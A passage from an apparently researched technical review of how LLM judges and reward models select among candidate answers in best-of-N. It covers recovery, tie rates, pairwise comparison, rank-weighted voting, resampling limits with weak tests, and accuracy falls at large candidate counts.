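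Of 26 language models that graded the same essays, 22 scored the disputed answers close to the two more generous examiners, and none consistently agreed with the stricter one. The number of essays was small, so the result may not hold for other exams. But developers who choose a judge by its agreement with the average examiner will tend to select one that shares the majority's reading of the rules, even where the rules do not settle the question.

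## Choosing one answer from a stored set

Someone using best-of-N wants to know how good the chosen answers are, which agreement figures don't measure directly. Researchers can measure it by generating several candidates for each prompt, storing them with reference labels, and applying different selection rules to the same sets. A rule might select the candidate the judge scored highest, the majority answer, or a random candidate. The labels also identify the best possible choice in each set.

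Every rule chooses from the same candidates, so any difference in the results comes from the rule. Testing a new rule also requires no new answers. But a replay can't show how a generator would change if developers trained it on the judge's scores.

### Recovery, ties and the two correlations

Landesberg replayed best-of-4 on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people question anonymous models. The candidates and labels come from the dataset described in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025). For each prompt, three candidates came from Llama 3.3 70B, two with the same instructions and one with different instructions, and the fourth came from the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The candidates were therefore fairly similar in quality, as they usually are in best-of-N. The judge scored each one from 0 to 100.

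Landesberg used the labels to calculate recovery, the share of the possible gain over a random choice that the judge's choices achieved. The tie rate is how often two candidates for the same prompt receive equal scores.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation of scores with labels, all candidates together | 0.47 |
| Correlation within prompts | 0.27 |
| Tie rate | 66.5% |
| Untied pairs in the right order | 67.6% |
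| Prompts on which the judge chose the best candidate | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |

A random choice would find the best candidate 25% of the time. Landesberg's other figures imply an average label of about 0.76 for a random choice, 0.78 for the judge's choice and 0.85 for the best candidate, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The overall correlation is higher than the within-prompt one because differences between prompts account for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. It adds up the agreement between prompts and the agreement within them, weighted by their shares of the variance:

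overall *r* = *r* between prompts × √(0.74 × 0.81) + *r* within prompts × √(0.26 × 0.19).

The second term is 0.27 × 0.22, or 0.06. The other 0.41 comes from differences between prompts. If everything else stayed the same, the overall correlation would still be 0.41 if the judge's scores were random within each prompt, and 0.63 if they matched the labels perfectly within each prompt.

If scores and quality were normally distributed, recovery would equal the within-prompt correlation, so we would expect 27% here instead of 21%. Ties probably explain much of the shortfall. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and on 99% of prompts at least two candidates tied for the top score. The final choice among tied candidates was random, so the judge helped mainly by ruling out weaker candidates.

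Twenty score levels would be enough if a judge spread its scores across them. In Landesberg's simulation, replacing a continuous scale with 20 levels reduced recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, while five levels reduced it to 40.8%. But a judge can give most responses the same score. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) examined a public sample of Landesberg and Narayan's data, in which the judge gave exactly 0.85 to 61% of 480 responses.

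Breaking ties helps only if the tie-breaker is related to quality. On 500 prompts, Landesberg had the judge score every candidate five times and averaged the results. This reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29% but raised accuracy by only three percentage points.

### Bad candidates make a judge look better

The dataset also contains a fifth candidate for each prompt, which Llama 3.3 70B made deliberately bad. Including these candidates raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%. The share of untied pairs in the right order rose from 67.6% to 88.2%.

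The judge still ordered 67.6% of the untied pairs of similar candidates correctly, as before, but it got 98.2% of the pairs with a bad candidate right. Such pairs make up only four of the ten for each prompt, but they seldom tie, so they are the majority of untied pairs. In Sood's sample, the judge tied 12 of 14 pairs from the same model with the same instructions, but only 2 of 20 pairs that included a deliberately bad answer. Adding a bad candidate therefore widens the range of quality and raises the judge's accuracy on untied pairs overall, which is the reverse of range restriction.

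The higher recovery figure would be relevant to a developer whose generator often produces obviously bad answers, because avoiding those answers then matters a lot. It would be very misleading for a developer who has four decent answers to each question.

### Five judges on the same prompts

Landesberg repeated the test with five other judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tie rate | Recovery |
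|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 18.6% |

For every judge, recovery differed from the within-prompt correlation by no more than about six points, as the rule for normal distributions predicts. The overall correlation always overestimated recovery.

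Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 were about equally accurate on the pairs they didn't tie, at 77.7% and 76.5%. GPT-5.2 had much higher recovery because it tied far fewer pairs. It probably decided harder pairs too, since a judge that ties most pairs tends to decide only the obvious ones.

The overall correlation is also higher than the within-prompt correlation when the labels come from an answer key. On 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, Landesberg found an overall correlation of 0.38, a within-prompt correlation of 0.30 and a recovery of 30%. The two correlations are closer here because 70% of the variation in correctness is between answers to the same problem.

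Developers often draw all the candidates from one model, which can make the choice even harder. In a pilot with four answers from Llama 3.3 70B to each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini's scores had an overall correlation of 0.70 with GPT-5.2's labels, but its recovery was only 2.2%. With so few prompts, the true recovery could be considerably higher.

### Single scores or direct comparisons

Landesberg measured how much direct comparison helps with ties by having a judge assess 7,000 pairs of answers in two ways. The judge first gave each answer its own score, then compared the two answers directly and could choose A, B or a tie.

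| | Single scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tie rate | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Right order, counting a tie as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery with two candidates | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Most of the gain came from the 3,662 pairs whose single scores tied but whose labels differed. In the direct comparison, the judge preferred one answer in 97.9% of these and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose with the gap in quality, from 66.3% for the smallest gaps to 94.1% for the largest. About 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which makes the recovery figures somewhat higher than they would be for similar candidates alone.

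With more than two candidates, the comparisons have to be combined. Landesberg first ranked four candidates for each of 3,741 prompts by their results in the available comparisons, and recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%. Hardly any of these prompts had all six possible comparisons, so Landesberg ran a stricter test with every pair. Landesberg also tested a version with only four comparisons per prompt, to match the number of tokens that single scores used.

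| Judge | Recovery with single scores | With all six comparisons | With four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (100 prompts) | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 (40 prompts) | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

Direct comparison did worse than single scores for both judges, even when it used more than twice as many tokens. This is surprising given the large gain with two candidates. Chance may explain part of it. The samples are small, and four comparisons did better than six for both judges, although the extra comparisons should add information. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery with single scores was also much lower here than its 43.6% on the larger sample.

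The gain may also be smaller with four candidates because comparisons can contradict each other. For example, A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A. In the SAGE tests, judges also often reversed their verdicts on similar answers when the order was swapped. A developer choosing among four candidates should therefore test both methods on sets of four instead of relying on results for pairs.

Another option is to use a better judge only on the prompts where it is likely to help. The margin between the two highest scores is a poor way to identify those prompts because it is nearly always zero. Landesberg had more success asking the judge for a range of plausible values with each score. Replacing the judge with the labels on the quarter of prompts with the widest ranges gave 26% of the maximum possible improvement over a random quarter, compared with 5% when the quarter was chosen by margin.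 The ranges were too narrow, containing the correct score 74% of the time instead of the intended 95%, but their width was still somewhat useful for choosing prompts.

### Limits of the reference labels

The labels in the main replay come from GPT-5, not from human raters. Landesberg and Narayan had it score each response once, at a temperature setting of 1.0, which makes a model's output vary from one run to the next. Recovery therefore measures how well a judge's choices score according to GPT-5. GPT-5.2's lead over the other four judges may partly reflect its similarity to GPT-5.

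Random errors in the labels also make judges look worse than they are. The optimizer's curse affects the labels too, so even a judge whose scores matched the true quality of every candidate would have a recovery below 100%. If half of the within-prompt variance in the labels were noise and everything were normally distributed, that judge's recovery would be 71%, and a judge with a measured within-prompt correlation of 0.27 would have a correlation of 0.38 with true quality.

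It is also unclear which model produced the main judge's scores. Landesberg names the same version of GPT-5 that wrote the labels. If that is right, the overall correlation of 0.47 is between two sets of scores from one model. But GPT-5's single scores had a recovery of 79.8% in the 40-prompt test, compared with 21.0% in the main replay. The stored judge scores that Landesberg and Narayan describe came from GPT-4.1-nano, a much smaller model. If the main replay used those scores, that would help explain the low recovery, and part of the gain from direct comparison would be due to a stronger judge. The small sample or different labels could also explain the discrepancy.

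The results for the five named judges and the mathematics problems don't depend on this question, so the difference between overall and within-prompt agreement is well supported. The size of the gain from direct comparison is less certain.

### Judges rank worse when right answers are rare

Questions with answer keys avoid most of these labeling problems. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judges rank right answers above wrong ones, using 15,336 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, graduate-level science, medicine and reasoning about stories. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote at least 16 answers to each question, with up to 128 attempts if right answers were scarce. A question's availability is the share of right answers in its stored set.

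Ji and colleagues then drew random groups of eight answers, up to five groups per question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, now acting as the judge, ranked the arguments in each group without seeing which option each one supported. This gave 823,988 pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

Where right answers were rarest, the rank AUC was below 0.5, so the judge put wrong answers above right ones more often than not. It rose steeply as right answers became more common. To describe the rise, Ji and colleagues fitted the curve

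AUC(*p*) = 0.5 + *A* × S(*β*(logit *p* − logit *m*)),

where *p* is availability, logit *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and S is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). *A* is the height of the rise and *β* its steepness. The midpoint *m* is the availability at which the curve has completed half of its rise above chance, and it was 14.7%. The curve can't go below 0.5, so it doesn't capture the judge's worse-than-chance rankings at the lowest availabilities.

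To test whether the judge did better on some questions only because it saw more right answers, Ji and colleagues built groups with exactly two right and six wrong answers for 12,184 questions. The pattern was much the same, with a midpoint of 12.2%, so the number of right answers does not fully explain why the judge does worse on some questions.

The midpoint was higher for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert-written questions, at 28.6% for multiple-choice questions and 36.9% for open-answer questions. DeepSeek itself checked the open answers against the reference answers, but its results agreed with a human check in 120 of 124 clear cases.

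The midpoint also varied between benchmarks within the main test, not only on Humanity's Last Exam. It was 29.8% for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 13.8% for MMLU-Pro, which covers a wide range of academic subjects. More than three-quarters of the groups in the main test came from MMLU-Pro, so the overall figure of 14.7% mostly describes that benchmark. Developers working on other kinds of questions shouldn't use it as a threshold.

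### The same judge with a different generator

The relationship between availability and ranking also depends on which model wrote the answers. Ji and colleagues had another language model, Mimo v2.5, answer 12,477 of the same questions with its internal reasoning off and then on. DeepSeek ranked both sets with the same average rank AUC, 0.849.

With Mimo's reasoning on, the rank AUC rose steeply with availability, with a midpoint of 19.0%. With reasoning off, it was almost flat, and the fitted curve explained only 2% of the variation between availability groups, so DeepSeek could recognize Mimo's right answers about as well when they were rare as when they were common. An average over all questions would have hidden this difference.

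The flat pattern didn't hold on every benchmark. On GPQA, DeepSeek was better at ranking Mimo's non-reasoning answers when more of them were correct, with a midpoint of 20.7%.

Changing the judge made less difference. When Mimo ranked DeepSeek's answers, the rank AUC again rose strongly with availability, whether or not Mimo used reasoning.

### Rarity, difficulty or plausible errors

Right answers are usually rare on difficult questions, so the judge may do badly because it can't solve them either. This fits the earlier finding by Krumdick and colleagues that judges were much less reliable on questions they couldn't answer. This explanation is especially likely here because DeepSeek both generated and judged the answers in the main test, so the questions with few right answers were the ones it usually got wrong.

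A judge that couldn't identify the right answer and had no other bias would rank candidates at random, giving a rank AUC of 0.5. A lower value means that the judge systematically ranked wrong answers above right ones. This can happen if the judge makes the same mistake as most of the candidates and ranks those candidates highly. It might also rate a popular wrong argument as more convincing than an unusual right one.

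The labels could also contribute. If the answer key is wrong, the answers it counts as right will be rare, and a good judge will rank them low. An answer can also select the right option for a bad reason. This was probably common when right answers were rare, because the prompts asked the generator to consider each option in turn and it had up to 128 attempts. The judge saw only the arguments, so it may have been justified in ranking some of these answers low.

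The experiment with Mimo shows that ranking isn't always harder when right answers are rare. However, it doesn't separate the effect of question difficulty from the effect of how plausible the wrong answers are. Without reasoning, Mimo may have failed on many questions that DeepSeek, the judge, could easily solve. Mimo's wrong arguments may also have been easier to recognize, whether or not DeepSeek could solve the question.

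Another experiment gives some evidence about what the judge uses. Ji and colleagues changed what the judge could see in 713 groups where wrong answers outnumbered right ones.

| What the judge saw | Rank AUC |
|---|---|
| Answers with their arguments | 0.684 |
| Arguments only | 0.655 |
| Answers only | 0.654 |
| Answers swapped between candidates | 0.568 |
| Arguments swapped between candidates | 0.482 |

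The judge could rank candidates fairly well from the answers alone, which suggests that it often worked out its own answer. But swapping the arguments between answers removed all of its ability to rank candidates, so it also relied heavily on the arguments. On the questions where right answers were rarest, swapping made no clear difference, perhaps because the arguments helped the judge little even when they were with their own answers.

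Low availability seems to be a sign that right answers are hard to tell from wrong ones, both because of the judge's own limits and because the errors are plausible. A more direct test would replace the wrong answers with those from another generator and keep the question, the judge and the right answers the same. If the rank AUC changed, the wrong answers would be the cause. Testing whether the judge can solve each question would then show how much of the remaining problem comes from the question being hard for the judge.

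### Combining rankings with votes

A majority vote counts how many candidates reached each answer and, unlike a judge, does not use their arguments. This works well when right answers are common, but it selects a popular error over a right answer that only one or two candidates found.

Letting the models that wrote the candidates discuss them does little to prevent this. In a separate test on 2,450 medical questions, Ji and colleagues had five copies of DeepSeek answer independently, and at least one copy was right on about 55% of the questions. A vote was right on 41.1%. Letting the copies read and respond to each other's answers raised accuracy only to 42.2% and took twice as many tokens. When the most common first answer was wrong and a less common one was right, the group reported that wrong answer 73% of the time.

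Ji and colleagues therefore combined votes with the judge's ranking. In a group of eight, the top-ranked candidate has a weight of 8ᵗ, the next 7ᵗ, and so on down to 1. The answer with the highest total weight wins. If *t* is 0, every candidate counts equally, as in an ordinary vote. If *t* is 5, the top-ranked candidate outweighs the other seven together, so its answer always wins.

For example, suppose the candidates ranked first and third give the right answer, and those ranked second, fifth, sixth and seventh all give the same wrong answer. The wrong answer wins an ordinary vote by four to two. With *t* = 2, the right answer has a weight of 64 + 36 = 100 and the wrong one has 49 + 16 + 9 + 4 = 78, so the right answer wins.

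The replay used 81,390 groups of eight from 16,278 questions, including the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam.

| Selection rule | Right answers chosen |
|---|---|
| Random candidate | 42.5% |
| Majority vote | 63.8% |
| Judge's first choice | 69.0% |
| Votes weighted by rank (*t* from 2 to 4) | 70.8% to 70.9% |

Most of the improvement over voting came from the judge's ranking, and keeping some weight on the votes added nearly two points more. Ji and colleagues tried every value of *t* on the same questions, which could slightly inflate the best value's score, but this hardly matters because the results from 2 to 4 were so similar. The best value varied between benchmarks and between combinations of models, so a developer would need to choose it on a separate set of labeled questions.

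How much the judge's first choice improved on a vote depended on how common right answers were:

| Share of right answers in the stored set | Judge's first choice compared with a vote |
|---|---|
| Above 0 and below 12.5% | +6.0 points |
| 12.5% to 62.5% | +7.9 points |
| Above 62.5% and below 100% | −3.2 points |

The judge improved on voting even where right answers were rare and its rankings were least reliable, because a right answer that few candidates gave almost never wins a vote. When most candidates were right, voting already worked well, and the judge sometimes chose a wrong answer over the right one that had won the vote. The judge's advantage over voting also shrank as the groups of candidates grew.

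The gain also depended heavily on the generator. With 16 candidates per question, choosing DeepSeek's top-ranked answer instead of voting raised accuracy from 20.3% to 57.7% when Mimo had answered without reasoning, but only from 61.8% to 64.8% when it had answered with reasoning. Even with the judge, accuracy on the candidates written without reasoning was lower than a plain vote achieved on those written with it.

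## What happens as the number of candidates grows

By 2024, many researchers hoped that a weak model could match a strong one by trying again until a verifier accepted its answer. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks. They used the few human-written tests that come with each task as the verifier. To determine whether an answer was actually correct, they used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, extended versions of the collections with many more tests.

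The verifier here is a test suite, which accepts or rejects programs as a neural network would and can make the same kind of mistake. One task is to return the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also rounded every number down to an integer, and the program passed because the original tests contained only integers.

### The ceiling on resampling

Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong, and the share that were wrong fell almost linearly as the models' single-attempt accuracy rose. For several weak models, even the accepted programs were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempt. More attempts couldn't bring these models level with GPT-4o, because accuracy levels off at the share of accepted programs that are right. The gap between weak and strong models was larger on tasks with poor tests, where fewer than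 90% of the accepted programs were right. Such tasks made up 70 of the 150 in HumanEval+ and 128 of the 321 in MBPP+, so better tests would raise the limit on accuracy considerably.

This is consistent with the finding by Zhou and colleagues that verifiers accept more of a strong generator's errors, because the two groups measured different things. Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is one minus precision. As in the earlier example of two generators, precision can be lower for the weaker generator even though the verifier catches a larger share of its errors. Iyengar calculated the share of wrong programs that verifiers accept on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems. This share rose with the generator's ability, so both findings hold for code.

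### Why the best number of attempts was often below ten

Stroebl and colleagues also report that the best number of attempts is often below ten, but this result depends on a penalty for wrong answers. Iyengar proves that without a penalty, drawing more candidates and submitting a random accepted one never lowers accuracy. Extra attempts can do more harm than good when wrong answers are penalized, because those attempts go mostly to hard tasks.

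A simplified model by Stroebl and colleagues, with figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, shows how this happens. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total. The generator gets 87% of its attempts right on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so an accepted program is right 96% of the time on an easy task but only 37% on a hard one.

The first attempt settles most of the easy tasks, and later attempts mostly add accepted programs for hard ones. With one attempt, the generator delivers a right program on 56% of tasks, and 16% of the accepted programs are wrong. With unlimited attempts, the figures are 72% and 28%. The best limit then depends on how much a wrong program costs compared with the value of a right one:

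| Cost of a wrong program, relative to the value of a right one | Best limit on attempts |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.7 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 (don't use the model) |

In replays with up to 200 stored programs per task, the best limit on the number of candidates was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the value of a right one. With smaller penalties, the best limit was much higher for the Code Llama and Command models. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference between model families.

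Developers without human-written tests often have a model write tests instead. *Verification Trap* (2026) studies programming tasks whose prompts contain a false premise. It selects among 64 programs using tests that a model wrote from the same premise. Adding more tests reduced wrong selections only slightly, because the new tests shared the old ones' mistake.

### Ten thousand answers per problem

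A reward model ranks candidates instead of accepting or rejecting them, so more candidates can lower accuracy even without a penalty. Yano and colleagues looked for this drop in accuracy in a public collection with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. The problems cover school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming. Six reward models that rank highly on a public benchmark scored the answers. For each number of candidates, the researchers drew that many stored answers at random, kept the highest-scoring one, and repeated this 1,000 times.

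Three sets of mathematics answers were scored by six reward models, giving 18 combinations. Right answers had the higher mean score in all 18, but wrong answers had the higher variance in 16. For individual pairs of a problem and a generator, both were true in about 71% of cases. If scores are normally distributed, this combination produces the reward-hacking pattern, in which accuracy rises and then falls as the number of candidates grows.

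However, the fall may not begin until there are far more candidates than a developer would use. The formula for *n*\* estimates the number of candidates at which the best wrong answer scores as high as the best right one. For one reward model (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2), it gives 18 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to school mathematics questions. On Pythia-12B's answers to competition problems, it gives about 10¹¹⁷, because the scores of right and wrong answers have almost equal spreads. These figures are rough because they combine many problems, while the formula applies to one problem at a time.

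The measured accuracies are more informative. The table gives them for four of the reward models, first for all problems and then for the problems where Yano and colleagues found reward hacking.

| Reward model | All problems, 32 candidates | All problems, 8,192 candidates | Hacked problems, 32 candidates | Hacked problems, 8,192 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
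| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

Over all problems, accuracy was still rising at 8,192 candidates, but each doubling added about one percentage point or less. These gains fell far short of what a perfect evaluator could achieve. Iyengar reports that on MATH problems from the same collection, with enough samples, at least one of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers is right 98% of the time, while the accuracy of a majority vote stays near 43%.

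Accuracy falls a lot on the hacked problems, but this is partly because the group was selected to contain problems where accuracy falls. Most sets of 8,192 draws from 10,000 answers include the single highest-scored answer, so the last column depends heavily on whether that answer is right. Most of the fall came at high candidate counts. With Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy on these problems was 15.8% with 32 candidates and still 15.1% with 1,024.

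The results give some support to the theory about spread. Skywork-V2-Qwen3-4B was the only reward model whose scores varied more for right answers than for wrong ones on either set of competition answers, and it also had the smallest fall on the hacked problems.

### Stopping without labels

Yano and colleagues turn their analysis into a stopping rule that can be used without knowing which answers are right. After each candidate, the rule fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far and treats the group with the higher mean as the right answers. It stops sampling if the other group has a wider spread and the estimated *n*\* is no larger than the number of candidates drawn. It never stops before 32 candidates, because the approximation is poor for small samples.

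With a maximum of 8,192 candidates, the rule saved between 21% and 32% of the samples for the four reward models in the table. Accuracy over all problems changed little, from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 0.7. On the hacked problems, the rule recovered only part of the lost accuracy. For example, it raised accuracy with Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B from 3.7% to 7.9%, which is still only half the accuracy with 32 candidates.

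The rule can go wrong if the two groups of scores don't correspond to right and wrong answers. If right answers have the lower mean and the wider spread, the rule treats them as wrong and stops when more candidates would help. Only 1.4% of the problem-generator pairs showed this pattern. The rule could also stop too early if the wrong answers have a long tail of low scores, as they do in Yano and colleagues' data.

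Other stopping rules treat the score as reliable and consider only whether a better one is worth the cost of more samples. *BEACON* (2025) updates an estimate of the score distribution after every sample, and stops when the expected improvement in the best score is worth less than the cost of another sample. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) also weighs score against cost without knowing the score distribution in advance. Such rules can save money, but they can't detect when higher scores no longer indicate better answers. Yano and colleagues compared their rule with five versions of the one in *Optimal Stopping*. With an average of 32 samples per problem, all the rules had an accuracy of about 32%. With an average of 1,024, Yano and colleagues' rule had an accuracy of 33.9%, and the four versions that could use that many samples had accuracies between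 31.5% and 32.2%.

### Failures in code generation

Gui and colleagues tested each of 13 reward models on five tasks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science, general academic knowledge, instruction following, and Python problems from MBPP+. Each task had about 500 prompts, with 32 stored answers per prompt. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4o-mini generated the answers.

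Tail excess measures failures at the top of the ranking. With 32 candidate programs, it is the share of correct programs among the four with the highest scores, minus the share among all 32. If half of all the programs are correct but only one of the top four is, the tail excess for that prompt is −25 percentage points. A negative average over prompts means that the programs the reward model scores highest are worse than a random choice. The measure uses only the order of the scores, so it can compare reward models with different scales.

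Tail excess was negative in six of the 65 combinations, all involving MBPP+. The last column shows how far accuracy with 32 candidates fell below its highest value.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Best number of candidates | Loss with 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 0.45 | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 0.39 | 1 | 16.5 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.48 | 1 | 7.6 points |
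| Eurus-7B | 0.54 | 2 | 5.9 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.46 | 1 | 4.5 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.51 | 2 | 4.3 points |

Rank accuracy, like rank AUC, is 0.5 for a random ranking. In four of the six cases it was lower, so the reward model generally ranked wrong programs above correct ones, not only at the top of the ranking. In those cases, accuracy fell from the second candidate onwards. Only Eurus-7B's accuracy clearly rose before falling, and it peaked at two candidates.

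The failures also depended on which model wrote the programs. Eurus-7B had a tail excess of +13.0 points on programs by Llama-3-8B-Instruct and −12.7 points on those by Claude 3 Haiku. The other five reward models also had a positive tail excess for some generators and a negative one for others. A reward model that works for one generator may therefore be harmful for another, even on the same task.

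Polish may help explain why this happens with code. The wrong programs with the highest scores were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, and more of them had valid syntax, a description of the function and an explanation outside the code. These are only correlations, so they don't show that polish caused the high scores. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) reports that reward models similarly overrate programs with small but fatal mistakes, such as using the wrong division operator. On average, they ranked programs that a quick filter would reject about 31 places too high. Filtering first and then ranking the remaining programs was nearly 12 times as fast as running the full tests, with 8% lower accuracy.

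Gui and colleagues ran a further test in mathematics, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers per question and four reward models scored them. With the questions and answers in their normal format, none of the eight accuracy curves showed a statistically supported fall as the number of candidates grew. There was such a fall when the Tulu-3 8B reward model scored answers to competition questions without being given the questions. Accuracy peaked at four candidates and was 6.0 points lower at 256.

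The missing question did not cause the whole fall. With a note in its place saying that the question was omitted, the fall shrank to 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. In the version that failed, the answer had also moved from the assistant's part of the conversation to the user's. This unfamiliar format may have contributed to the larger fall, so developers should check that they send candidates in the format the reward model was trained on.

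### Budget caps and ordinary rank accuracy

Gui and colleagues use tail excess to decide when to limit the number of candidates. They split the prompts for each combination in half. If the tail excess is negative in one half, they find the number of candidates that works best there and use it as a cap in the other half. Otherwise they keep all 32. Then they swap the halves. Testing the cap on different prompts matters because the highest point of a noisy curve tends to be too high, for the same reason that a winning score does.

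Compared with always using 32 candidates, the caps raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points on the six failing combinations and 0.9 points over all 65. A softer method, which chooses at random but favors high-ranked candidates, did about as well, with average gains of 9.2 and 0.7 points.

Tail excess in one half predicted whether a cap would help in the other with a score of 0.983, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary rank accuracy scored 0.972, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Caps clearly helped in only nine of the 130 halves, which makes it hard to tell two good predictors apart. The spread of the highest scores, which needs no labels, reached only 0.355.

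Rank accuracy did so well because every reward model that ranked the top candidates badly also ranked poorly in general. Tail excess would have an advantage if an evaluator ranked most candidates well but failed at the very top. Gui and colleagues produced this case in simulations, but none of the 65 real combinations was a clear example. A developer with a small labeled set can therefore start with rank accuracy within prompts, and should be wary of best-of-N if that accuracy is close to 0.5.

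### How common are these failures?

Yano and colleagues suggest that reward hacking is frequent, while Gui and colleagues call it rare. Much of the disagreement comes from what they count. In Yano and colleagues' data, the scores have a pattern that predicts an eventual fall in 71% of cases. Gui and colleagues count combinations where the highest-scored answers were worse than average, which happened in six out of 65.

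The two groups also measure accuracy over different units, since Yano and colleagues' 71% refers to individual problems, while Gui and colleagues average over hundreds of prompts. An average can rise even if most problems get worse. Suppose a generator is right 30% of the time on each of 100 problems. With very many candidates, the evaluator always picks a right answer on 40 problems and always picks a wrong one on the other 60. Average accuracy rises from 30% to 40%, although accuracy falls on 60 problems. This may be why accuracy in Yano and colleagues' data kept rising overall while it fell sharply on some problems.

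A stored set of 32 answers is too small to reveal a fault that affects only the top 0.1% of scores, and no stored set can rule out a fall in accuracy beyond its own size. Yet larger sets didn't reveal widespread falls in average accuracy. Gui and colleagues found none in mathematics with 256 answers in the normal format, and the averages for four of Yano and colleagues' reward models were still rising at 8,192 answers.

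The effects of task and model age are harder to separate. The 13 reward models in the comparison of five tasks date from 2024 or earlier, and so do the generators. Gui and colleagues found no clear fall with newer Skywork models, but tested them only on mathematics. Yano and colleagues included some programming problems, but averaged the results with those for mathematics. Recent reward models may therefore still fail on code. Scoring the same programs with old and new reward models would test this directly. Neither study covers the strongest language-model judges of 2026, which may behave differently from reward models.

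These results don't support a universal limit on how many candidates are useful. Four of the reward models on MBPP+ made results worse as soon as a second candidate was added, while others were still slightly useful with thousands. By contrast, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that accuracy levels off or falls beyond about 64 to 256 candidates because errors in the reward model dominate.

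In most cases, though, the useful gains in accuracy come early. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, examined 185 sets of scored answers and found that the median accuracy curve came within about three percentage points of its highest value by ten candidates. So for most developers, the cost of generating more candidates will become a reason to stop before accuracy starts to fall.

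### Choosing a number from a measured curve

A developer can measure accuracy for every number of candidates up to 64 and pick the best, but an ordinary confidence interval isn't valid for that pick because it assumes the point was chosen in advance. Sarkar and Baichoo calculate how many answers are needed to guarantee the accuracy of the whole curve on a benchmark of 100 questions. Generating 64 answers per question, or 6,400 in all, gives an unbiased estimate of every point. Guaranteeing with 95% confidence that all 64 estimates are within about three percentage points of the true values takes 192,000 answers with a standard method, while their own method needed 79,133.

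Rare answers account for part of this loss of accuracy. Suppose that, on questions the evaluator otherwise gets right, about one answer in 700 is wrong but scores above all the others. Such an answer would appear in only 1.5% of sets of ten candidates, but in about 9% of sets of 64, where it could lower accuracy by up to nine points. A developer has to generate many answers to rule this out.

Choosing a good number of candidates is easier than proving that the whole predicted curve is accurate, because an error that affects all the options equally doesn't change which one is best. Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, relies on this. From a sample of tasks, typically with 8 to 64 labeled answers each, it estimates how difficult the tasks are and how often the verifier errs. It then predicts the success of each way of spending the budget. Across the main tests, SPLIT came within 0.8 points of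 the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. But when the system kept the highest-scored candidate, SPLIT was no better than simple curve fitting at forecasting accuracy for numbers of candidates far beyond those in the sample.

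## Tests on plans and agent records

Plans are harder to score than single answers because they have many steps, and one bad step can ruin the whole plan. An itinerary with excellent hotels can still fail if it reaches the main museum on a day it is closed. A plan can also be feasible but poor. And two very different plans can be equally good, so a reference plan is less useful to a judge than an answer key.

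Records of an agent's work are even harder to judge. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) points out that a check of the computer's final state does not cover how the agent reached it. To judge the whole run, a language model may have to read hundreds of steps and decide which of tens of subgoals each step serves.

Many planning systems also use evaluators before a plan is finished. In a tree search, the generator proposes several next steps, the evaluator scores them, and the system continues from the highest-scoring ones. The evaluator therefore has to predict whether an unfinished plan can still succeed.

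### How one wrong score can end a search

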